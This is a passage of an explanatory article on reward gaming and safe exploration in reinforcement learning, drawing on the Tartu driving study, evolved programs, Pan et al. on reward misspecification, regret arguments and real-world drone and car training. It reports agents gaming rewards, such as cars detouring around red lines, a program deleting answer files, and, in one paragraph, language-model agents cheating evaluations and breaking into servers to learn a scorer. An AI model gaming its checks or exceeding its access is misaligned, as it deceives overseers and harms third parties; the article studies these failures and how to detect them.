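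Suppose the robot gains 1 point per metre, loses 5 points each time the bumper closes, and hits furniture every 3 metres whichever way it drives. Over 3 metres, driving forward earns 3 − 5 = −2 points, while driving backwards earns 3 because the collision doesn't close the bumper. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers the forward total to −47 and leaves the backward total at 3, so a heavier crash penalty gives the robot a stronger incentive to reverse into the furniture.

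A person who judges the agent can also miss a failure. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

### A braking force of zero

In the 1990s, the software researcher R. Feldt used an evolutionary method to produce control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The plane catches a cable attached to tape on two drums, and a computer decides how hard to brake the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the plane has to stop within 335 metres without exposing the pilot to more than 2.8 g, and the forces on the cable and the aircraft are also limited. The planes weigh 4 to 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. At the highest speed, stopping within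 335 metres takes about 1.5 g on average, so a program has to brake firmly without exceeding the limits.

The method starts with random programs, favours those that score best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. Each program brakes a simulated plane and receives penalty points for missing the requirements, so a perfect program scores 0. The score plays the same role as the return in reinforcement learning.

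Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, much as an old mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 0. The simulator then recorded no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, although such a stop would have torn a real aircraft apart.

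The collection dates this episode to 1997. Feldt's own 1998 paper does not mention the overflow, but it warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because a mistake there affects every program. In the paper's experiment, the best of 80 programs failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst failed on 3,609. Failures this frequent suggest that the loophole no longer existed.

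Errors in how a simulator handles contact matter especially when an agent is learning to avoid crashes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes simulated soft robots that evolved to have very few body cells. The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies to save computation, and during a long step the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. It then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robots used these pushes to drift quickly across the ground. A driving simulator could have a related weakness. If it checked for contact only ten times a second, a car at 30 metres per second would move 3 metres between checks and could pass through a thin barrier.

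Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator errors matter outside simulators because the underlying cause is a false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. In their example, the designers of a system that directs real traffic might assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, but a capable enough agent could find one.

### Training cars on the map of a real city

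The Tartu study is a more recent example, and an unusually detailed one because Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of their cars' violations one by one. They hope to use such a policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a map of the city. The map covers 436 kilometres of lanes, from small residential streets to junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes.

Each episode takes place in a square 200 metres across and starts with 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses. About nine in ten are moving, and copies of the same policy drive them. The simulator also places up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside and adds pedestrians who cross along fixed paths, sometimes away from a crosswalk. Traffic lights are off in half the episodes. In the others they change at random, staying in each state for 0.5 to 10 seconds.

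Besides the points for waypoints and the penalty for hitting vehicles, the reward contains these terms:

| What the car does | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the edge of the road at v m/s | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Touches a traffic-light line while it is red | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerates, brakes or corners at over 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Faces against its lane | up to about −C per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
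| Strays from its preferred line in the lane | about −C per metre and step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Drives along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | fixed |

The agent gets no penalty for driving past a stop sign. The map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and give-way signs are much more common in Tartu. Sisask and colleagues therefore treated every such line as a give-way line, where a car should stop only if it has to let somebody pass. They also added no reward for giving way at these lines.

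They trained two networks for eight to ten days each on one graphics processor. The Deep Sets network condenses each group of nearby objects into a fixed-size summary and has a memory of earlier steps. The Transformer relates every object to every other but uses only the current step. The Deep Sets network ran faster and collected 630 years of driving in that time, compared with 57 for the Transformer. Larger networks had brought little improvement in trials.

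### How far the cars fell short of Gigaflow

For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set every penalty to the highest weight used in training. They then drove each route on three CARLA benchmarks three times, with these average driving scores:

| Set of routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

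The Deep Sets network scored slightly higher than the Transformer on the CARLA test routes, although it completed only 56 per cent of the distance on average, compared with the Transformer's 84 per cent. It probably had fewer chances to lose points for infractions because it didn't get as far, so its higher score doesn't show that it drove better.

The policies left their route in 45 per cent of scenarios and got stuck in 17 per cent. Some cars turned the wrong way when stopped vehicles blocked the path to the next waypoint. Others tried to overtake and stopped face to face with an oncoming car. That car followed fixed rules and did nothing to clear the blockage. In training, a copy of the same policy would have driven the other car and might have moved aside.

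On Waymax, the benchmark of recorded traffic scenes, the Transformer collided in 2.20 per cent of scenarios, against 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures on this benchmark:

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared directly in front of the car or inside it | 20% |
| The car drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| The car turned away from the edge too sharply and its rear hit the edge | 14% |
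| The car hit a vehicle that braked in front of it or came from the side | 14% |
| The car left too little room when passing | 13% |
| The car moved into another vehicle's lane | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

The named causes are driving errors or, in a fifth of the cases, faults in how the scene began. None involves gaming the reward, which already penalised contact with vehicles and road edges. On CARLA, some cars also hit light poles because the policy could not observe them. The researchers had left the poles out of its input because the simulator represents each one by a box that extends over the lane.

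### Around the red light

The Transformer ran red lights on the CARLA test routes more than a hundred times as often as Gigaflow's policy. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's violations. In about 16 per cent of them, the car gamed the reward by driving around the red line in the oncoming lane.

The reward weights help explain why the detour could be worthwhile. At the test settings, touching the red line subtracts 1 point. Facing against the lane subtracts about 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 per second, if the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane. A two-second detour would then subtract half a point, which is half the penalty for touching the line. Waiting subtracts nothing, but it delays the waypoints, which are each worth 0.25 points and normally about five seconds apart. Whether the detour earns more than waiting therefore depends on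 how long the light stays red.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents evidently don't always exploit a loophole in their reward. Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its traffic lights and its penalty for crossing on red were very similar to theirs. Gigaflow's wrong-way penalty is also about the same size as theirs, at 0.28 points per second for a car moving at 10 m/s when the penalty has its highest weight.

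In the other 84 per cent of the red-light violations, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green to yellow to red, but had not yet driven fully into the junction. CARLA counts this as running a red light. The training simulator penalises a car only if part of it is touching the line while the light is red, so it would not penalise a car that had just cleared the line. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains the violations, but they did not test the hypothesis by retraining the policy with CARLA's definition.

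If this explanation is right, most of these cars were obeying the rule as they had learned it. A reader who saw only the benchmark's total would conclude that the policy ignored red lights, even though the training reward showed hardly any violations.

### A rule the cars never had

The policy also broke CARLA's stop-sign rule often. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations and sorted them:

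| What happened at the stop sign | Share |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or the car did not need to interact with it | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and caused a dangerous situation | 14% |

Calling this gaming would be misleading, because an agent that games a rule avoids the penalty while breaking the rule's purpose, and here there was no penalty to avoid. In the 62 per cent of cases without a conflict, the cars behaved as the designers wanted at a Tartu give-way line, though a human driver who did the same at a real stop sign would be breaking the law. The dangerous cases, of which there were about 16, would be failures under either the give-way or the stop rule.

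The researchers also tested whether the lines influenced the cars. They built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, and the car on the side road in only 41 per cent. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the same car gave way in all but one scenario. In that one, the car on the side road gave way only when the line was hidden.

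The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. This makes sense, since a collision lowers both cars' reward and neither gains any by obeying the sign. This works when every car runs the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

Hiding a marker in this way could help show whether an agent is gaming a rule or was never given one. An agent that games a red line has learned to respond to it, so it should stop taking the detour when the line is hidden. An agent that was never given the rule should behave the same with or without the marker, as the Tartu cars did at stop lines. Fixing a missing rule requires a new reward term, while fixing a gamed rule requires a term that measures something else. Increasing the weight of an existing term would not solve either problem, and at the red light it would make the detour more attractive.

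The car learned some traffic rules without a special reward for them. In 128 scenarios where it had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it turned from the wrong lane only once, though before left turns it usually changed lanes just one to three seconds in advance. At crosswalks, it stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios where a pedestrian was waiting at the side of the road. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and cut across in front in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count driving behind as yielding, which gives 85 per cent in total, though a pedestrian might not feel safe with a car passing behind them.

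### What the weights can and cannot change

Randomising the reward weights produced drivers with different habits. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, Sisask and colleagues found that only 1 per cent of pairs of cars both had a collision weight below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 8 per cent of collisions. Cars also kept close to their preferred distance from the middle of the lane, except when that distance was near the upper limit of 30 centimetres to the right, probably because the road edge left too little room.

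In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1. If weights made no difference, the figure would be about 19 per cent, since each car has a 90 per cent chance of a weight of at least 0.1 (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight hardly mattered. A careful driver cannot always avoid a careless one, so setting one car's weight to the maximum controls only part of its crash risk.

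### Whether a more capable agent games less

A more capable driving agent should make fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at finding loopholes in its reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm can find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a weaker one would find a solution closer to it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed rewards for four kinds of task: controlling traffic, setting rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. For each task they also defined a true reward, which the agent never received in training. They varied the agent's capability, mainly by changing the size of its neural networks.

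One of the traffic tasks is a motorway with a slip road. Simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and the agent controls the acceleration of some of the cars. The true reward is higher for short journeys and gentle acceleration. One flawed reward replaces journey time with average speed. Under this reward, the agent's cars merged and slowed the traffic slightly when its network was small, but stopped on the slip road and never merged when the network was larger.

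An invented example shows how this raises the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling along the motorway at 30 m/s, and a merging car would slow all 21 cars to 28 m/s. If it stays stopped on the slip road instead, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6 m/s, so the reward is higher. On a 3-kilometre trip, everyone's journey takes 107 seconds if the car merges. If it waits ten minutes first, 20 drivers take 100 seconds and one takes 700, so the average journey time rises to 129 seconds.

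Pan and colleagues tried four flawed rewards on traffic, including some on a second road where four lanes narrow to two and then one:

| Flaw in the traffic reward | What happened to the true reward as networks grew |
|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Dropped sharply |
| Average speed instead of journey time | Dropped sharply |
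| Speed measured only near the merge | Dropped sharply |

For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell while the reward the agent received rose. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. These sudden drops are a problem for safety testing because a designer who tried only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. On the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, with the network size unchanged.

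In most cases, the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true reward beforehand, even when the trained agent went on to exploit the difference between them. A correlation only describes the behaviour in the sample used to calculate it, and further training can lead the agent to behaviour that was rare or absent in that sample.

In the other four cases, larger networks did not cause this harm. One version of the Atari game rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, and the same skill helped them survive longer and score more points by passing checkpoints.

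Gigaflow's policy had about ten times as many parameters as Tartu's and far more practice, and it ran far fewer red lights. The two systems differ in too many ways to show that capability made the difference, but the comparison is evidence against a simple rule that more capable agents game their rewards more.

Much more capable agents, built on language models, also game their evaluations. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to decide how to score attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the results robust. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a cyber-security evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to have been to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

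### Finding the loophole

A suspiciously good score is often the earliest sign of gaming. Feldt looked for an error because nearly perfect programs had appeared far too soon. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case in GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. GenProg scored each repaired program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although all of them were still broken. One had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave every program full marks.

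The score alone doesn't show whether an agent has found an excellent solution or a loophole, so somebody has to look at its behaviour. The Tartu recordings clearly showed which cars drove around the red line and which, a much larger number, crossed it in a way that training allowed. This manual work takes so much time that Sisask and colleagues tested only one of their two networks for adherence to traffic rules. A system that drove for millions of kilometres between incidents would be even harder to check by eye.

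A held-out metric, one not used in training, can show where to look for problems. In the Tartu study, CARLA's count of red-light violations was such a metric. It defined a violation differently from the training penalty, so it still counted the detour that cars used to avoid that penalty. It also counted cars that had already passed the line, so it could point to a problem but not identify it. If the designer starts adjusting the reward to improve such a metric, the metric gradually loses its value as an independent check.

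Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors measure how differently an unknown policy would act from a trusted policy, which a person has judged acceptable, in the same situations. They tested three detectors on five sets of policies and scored each by the probability that it would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best detector for each set scored between 71 and 89 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one set. The detectors could also flag an agent that has found a better way to drive, since it too would act differently from the trusted policy.

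### Closing it without opening another

The Tartu red line stands in for the designers' goal of keeping cars out of the junction while the light is red. Sisask and colleagues propose a more direct approach, an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. The agent would then no longer be able to avoid a penalty by using the oncoming lane.

If the new penalty applied to every car inside the junction during a red light, it would also punish a car that had entered on green and was still crossing when the light changed. An agent might then learn to brake hard at a green light or to race through the junction. To prevent this, the designers would have to record when each car entered and decide exactly where entering begins, which CARLA and the Tartu simulator define differently.

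For some rules, nobody knows how to write the penalty. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a stop line. They suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers, as Cornelisse and colleagues have done. In 2016, OpenAI similarly proposed training the CoastRunners boat on recordings of human players, because nearly all of them would try to finish the race. It also suggested using human feedback on the agent's behaviour and learning a common-sense reward from many similar games.

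OpenAI pointed out a risk in that last idea. An agent that had learned from many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as a minor mistake everywhere. Human feedback can also go wrong, as it did with the robot hand in front of the camera, though Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct such mistakes.

Fixing one loophole in a reward often exposes another, because the agent's next-best behaviour may also be a trick. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an attempt to breed simulated creatures that jump. At first, the score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that did not move. The experimenter, Krcah, then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Scores improved almost tenfold, but the creatures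 had become long poles with heavy heads that toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

Patching can eventually succeed. The evolved repair programs eventually produced software that worked after researchers changed the tests or banned certain behaviour. Other simulated creatures had exploited physics errors, but they developed realistic ways of moving after their designer, Karl Sims, fixed the simulator.

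In one case from the collection, a researcher named Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested every mutated organism in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because some organisms had evolved to respond to the test's fixed inputs by not copying themselves. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could reproduce quickly afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates in the population itself, instead of in a separate test, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

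## Why trial and error needs mistakes, and what they cost in the real world

The boat, the digital organisms and the Tartu cars could fail as often as necessary because somebody could always restart the program. Restarting a program can't undo a serious crash in a real car or the harm to a person it hits. An agent could avoid this problem by learning what is dangerous without doing anything dangerous, but no agent can be sure of doing this from its own experience alone.

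### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a car drives the same road every day for 1,000 days and earns 1 point a day. It has never tried a certain side road. The car could be in either of two worlds, which are identical except for that side road. In the cliff world, the side road ends at a cliff, and a car that takes it earns nothing that day or any later day. In the shortcut world, it is a better route, and a car that takes it earns 2 points a day from then on.

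1. Until the car turns into the side road, it observes exactly the same things in both worlds, so its experience cannot tell it which world it is in.
2. It therefore behaves the same way in both. If it would try the side road after k days in the cliff world, it would also do so after k days in the shortcut world.
3. In the cliff world, the best possible total is 1,000 points. The car earns k points before it falls, so it misses out on 1,000 − k.
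4. In the shortcut world, the best possible total is 2,000 points. The car earns 1 point instead of 2 on each of the first k days, so it misses out on k.
5. The two losses add up to 1,000 whatever k is, so the car loses at least 500 points in one of the worlds.

| When the car tries the side road | Loss in the cliff world | Loss in the shortcut world |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 1,000 | 0 |
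| After 500 days | 500 | 500 |
| Never | 0 | 1,000 |

Deciding at random doesn't help, because the average losses still add up to 1,000. Nor does more time, because over 10,000 days they add up to 10,000. Researchers call the gap between the best possible total and the agent's total its regret. A good learning algorithm usually comes with a proof that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. Here the average daily loss stays at half a point or more in one of the two worlds.

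*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which.

Most theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. In the cliff world, if somebody towed the car back to the start every ten days, the car would lose at most 10 points by trying the side road, and would learn from this to avoid it. Simulators provide such a reset after every episode. Some proofs instead assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so there is always a way back up the cliff.

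Some proofs instead compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because no other action there would be any better.

An agent could also start with an assumed probability p that the side road leads to a cliff. Its expected score from trying the road on the first day is then 2,000 × (1 − p) points, so it should try whenever p is below one half. But the designer supplies p, and the car may discover that it is wrong only by going over the cliff. If p is set at 1 per cent, the expected score is 1,980 points, but if such roads really end at a cliff 99 per cent of the time, the car will get 20 on average.

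*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) sets up a similar test with agents that start out believing there is either a 99 per cent or a 1 per cent chance that their world is risky. It proposes instead an agent that assigns no single probability to the risk and guards against the worst case. On the side-road problem, this approach would mean never finding the shortcut.

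### Curiosity and the cat

An agent might reject this caution and keep exploring until it has learned everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what happens to such an agent. The paper considers a very general learner, which starts by treating any world that a computer program could describe as possible. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value available from its current situation. This requirement is modest because an agent that has fallen off a cliff can still meet it by doing the best it can from the bottom.

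The theorem makes one assumption about the real world, called No Heaven, that no course of action leads to near-maximum rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to the agent or become permanently impossible for it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. An incapacitated car could not crash, presumably because it could not drive.

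The first of the proof's two parts shows that the agent must keep trying every behaviour in every situation that keeps coming up. Suppose it gives up on some behaviour after ten attempts. There is a possible world identical to the real one except that an eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences there and also give up, so it would fall short of the best value in that world, which contradicts the definition. The same reasoning applies if it gives up after a million attempts.

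The rest is arithmetic. If some behaviour has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.001, this is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. It approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to approach the best value on average over time.

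An agent can avoid this fate if it stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts giving a reward. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that receiving 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.

At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should try it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 never gives a reward is 102/103, and another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent then does better to settle for 0.5, even though action 1 might have begun to give rewards at the next step. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it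 bothered him that he could never find out.

The theorems describe what happens over unlimited time, so they give little indication of how soon an exploring agent will come to harm. They also apply to agents that treat every computable world as possible, which a driving policy doesn't do. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving car crashes as a difficulty that might go away in practice as AI advances, and they are more worried about advanced agents in an open-ended world. The two-world argument is more relevant to a car that learns from scratch, because such a car cannot at first tell a wall from a lane marking.

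### What can break the deadlock

The car on the familiar road needs some information that its own experience does not provide. There are four main sources:

- **A known constraint.** The designer tells the car which roads end at cliffs, so it has nothing dangerous left to learn about them.
- **A safe fallback.** The car can always do something harmless, such as stopping. This keeps it safe while it is unsure, but it learns nothing about the side road by standing still.
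- **A helper.** Somebody who knows the area can tell the car what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this isn't enough by itself, because the agent also has to decide when to ask.
- **Similarity between states.** The car may have learned about one steep drop from a helper or a minor accident, and can treat other steep drops in the same way.

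Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world and asks a mentor what to do when a state is unlike those it has seen. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor falls to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor would.

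Cohen and colleagues also let a mentor do the exploring, and prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) reverses the reasoning that makes the curious agent try everything. Its agent considers it possible that any event it has never seen will bring the lowest possible reward forever, so it rates unfamiliar situations as bad. Over T steps, the expected number of times it hands control to a mentor to explore grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, which is a shrinking share of the steps.

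### Learning when to do nothing

A mentor may not be available, especially when a company has deployed many machines at once. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without one. In each round, it sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits to a policy that it already has. The point where all the numbers are 0 stands for the most familiar situation, and the distance from there, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar x is. Their result rests on several assumptions:

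- Abstaining always earns exactly 0, and the agent learns nothing from it.
- Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount.
- Committing earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation.
- Similar situations have similar rewards. If two situations are a distance d apart, the rewards for committing differ by at most L × d, and the agent knows L.
- Situations arrive independently of one another from a fixed distribution.

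An agent with T rounds ahead of it sets a boundary at distance ln T, the natural logarithm of T, and abstains almost everywhere beyond it. With a million rounds, the boundary is at about 13.8. If L is 1, committing once inside the boundary can lose the agent about 14 points on average, which it can make up for later.

The algorithm divides the region inside the boundary into small boxes and keeps an average of the rewards earned in each. The agent commits in a box until an optimistic estimate, the average plus a margin for error, is below zero, and then never commits there again. The agent still learns from mistakes, but it makes them only where the similarity assumption limits how bad they can be.

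Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and P is the probability that a situation lies beyond the boundary. The first part covers mistakes inside the boundary, and the second covers rewards that the agent misses by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

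But the average loss can approach zero extremely slowly. If we ignore the logarithms, cutting the first part of it to a tenth takes 10^(n+2) times as many rounds when n numbers describe a situation. That is 10,000 times as many rounds for two numbers and a trillion times as many for ten. A Tartu car observes several hundred numbers. Liaw and Plaut say that the bound is most meaningful with few dimensions.

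They also show when caution stops working. Suppose every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, and committing earns 1 point in one possible world but 1 − L × T in another. The agent has to risk losing nearly L × T points to find out which world it is in, so the deadlock returns and no algorithm can guarantee a small regret. An agent that ignores unfamiliarity and always commits in the first round can do even worse, because its expected loss can be infinite if very distant situations are common enough.

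The similarity assumption is hard to accept for crashes. A car one centimetre from a wall has lost nothing, but it may lose a great deal by moving one centimetre further, so no moderate value of L describes the change. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real rewards may not be smooth and that real situations may depend on one another. Their agent also starts with a policy that works in familiar conditions, unlike an agent trained from scratch.

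### How many kilometres it takes to show that crashes are rare

Even after an agent has learned to avoid crashes, it takes an enormous amount of driving to show how well. If each trip has a probability p of a crash, the probability of n trips in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a crash rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence once this probability has fallen to 0.05, which happens after about

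n = 3/p

trips. The 3 is a rounded value of ln 20. To rule out one crash per 1,000 trips, a car has to complete about 3,000 trips without a crash.

The same rule applies to distance. To show that a car crashes less often than once per 829,000 kilometres, the American average for police-reported crashes, testers need about 2.5 million crash-free kilometres. One car driving day and night at 50 km/h would take more than five and a half years to cover that distance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator produces 42 years of driving in an hour.

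| Human crash rate to beat | Crash-free distance for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One crash per 24,800 km (ride-hail drivers in San Francisco) | 74,000 km | 114,000 km |
| One police-reported crash per 829,000 km | 2.5 million km | 3.8 million km |
| One fatal crash per 105 million km | 313 million km | 482 million km |

Estimates of the human crash rate vary by source. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 770,000 kilometres, which is close to the figure in the table. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an earlier calculation by Smith, who assumed one crash per 160,000 miles, about three times the police-reported rate. At Smith's rate, a car would have to drive 725,000 miles (1.2 million kilometres) without a crash to show with 99 per cent confidence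 that it crashes less often than human drivers. The fatal-crash rate in the table also comes from Smith's calculation.

By April 2013, Google's self-driving cars had covered 435,000 miles on public roads with one crash, which Google said happened while a person was driving. This was well short of the 725,000 miles in Smith's calculation, which also requires the car to drive without human assistance. If a safety driver can take over, a crash-free distance measures how safe the car and the driver are together.

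A test that allows no crashes will fail many safe cars. In a test of 2.5 million kilometres, a car twice as safe as the average American driver would have 1.5 crashes on average, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing. Even a car ten times as safe as that driver would fail about a quarter of the time. If testers accept one crash, they need about 3.9 million kilometres to support the same claim.

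In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of how reliably vehicles avoid deaths and injuries, because these are so rare. They estimated that demonstrating this reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

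Test kilometres are evidence about the policy that drove them, but while an agent is still learning, each update changes its policy. Testers would then have to start counting again or have some other reason to believe that the update made nothing worse.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

The Gigaflow cars still crashed after about a year of simulated driving and could avoid collisions after about ten years. On real roads, that training would have caused many accidents, which is why developers usually train in a simulator. Those who train in the real world mostly use machines that are cheap, slow or closely supervised.

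In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) used a small hobby drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, with a cheap, easily replaced protective hull so that it could withstand collisions. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and tried another direction, repeating this until it had a crash it couldn't recover from. In 40 hours of flying, it collided 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments, or about once every 12.5 seconds.

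Gandhi and colleagues wanted these collisions because recordings of human pilots contain hardly any. The drone's accelerometer detected the moment of impact. The software labelled images from the start of each flight as safe and those just before the impact as dangerous, and ignored the ones in between. A neural network learned to predict from an image whether the drone should keep flying straight. Later flights used the trained network, so the drone collided only where the network failed, which produced harder examples.

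The experiment gives an unusually clear count of how many times a machine collided with obstacles to learn about them. It isn't reinforcement learning from scratch, though, because the network classified images instead of maximising a return, and most of it had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

To steer, the drone compared the network's predictions for the left part, the right part and the whole of its camera image. Gandhi and colleagues tested it in six places, with five flights in each. They compared it with a drone steered by a network that estimates distances, and with people who saw only the drone's camera image. The figures are average distances in metres before a collision:

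| Place | Drone trained on crashes | Drone using estimated distances | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 27.9 | 3.1 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 54.0 | 14.0 | 99.9 |
| Entrance hall | 42.3 | 13.4 | 119.6 |
| Corridors with right-angled turns | 22.4 | 11.6 | 70.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 115.2 | 24.9 | 95.7 |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | 86.9 | 25.5 | 69.3 |

The drone beat the estimated-distance method everywhere and the human pilots in the two hallways, although it had already trained on the office floor and in the entrance hall. Even after 11,500 collisions, it hit something every 22 to 115 metres on average, a rate that may be acceptable for a toy in a plastic hull but not for a car.

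### A car with a safety driver

A year later, a real car learned to drive by reinforcement learning while a person prevented crashes. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram electric car with two seats. The car had to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road at no more than 10 km/h. Its policy started from random settings and received one camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle.

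The reward was the car's forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not get back, the safety driver took over, ending the episode, and returned the car to the middle of the lane. The car's only penalty was losing the reward it could have earned in the rest of that episode, so the value of a state was roughly the distance the car could expect to travel before the next intervention.

The car explored by adding random variations to its steering and speed. Kendall and colleagues had to tune these variations with the safety driver in mind. Larger, longer-lasting variations expose the agent to more situations, but a person can more easily anticipate smaller ones that quickly die away.

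They compared two versions of the learner. One used the camera image directly, while the other first compressed it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise images in a few numbers. Each row shows the best result for that method:

| Method | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Test distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 m |
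| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 m |
| Learning from the full image | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 m |
| Learning from the compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no interventions |

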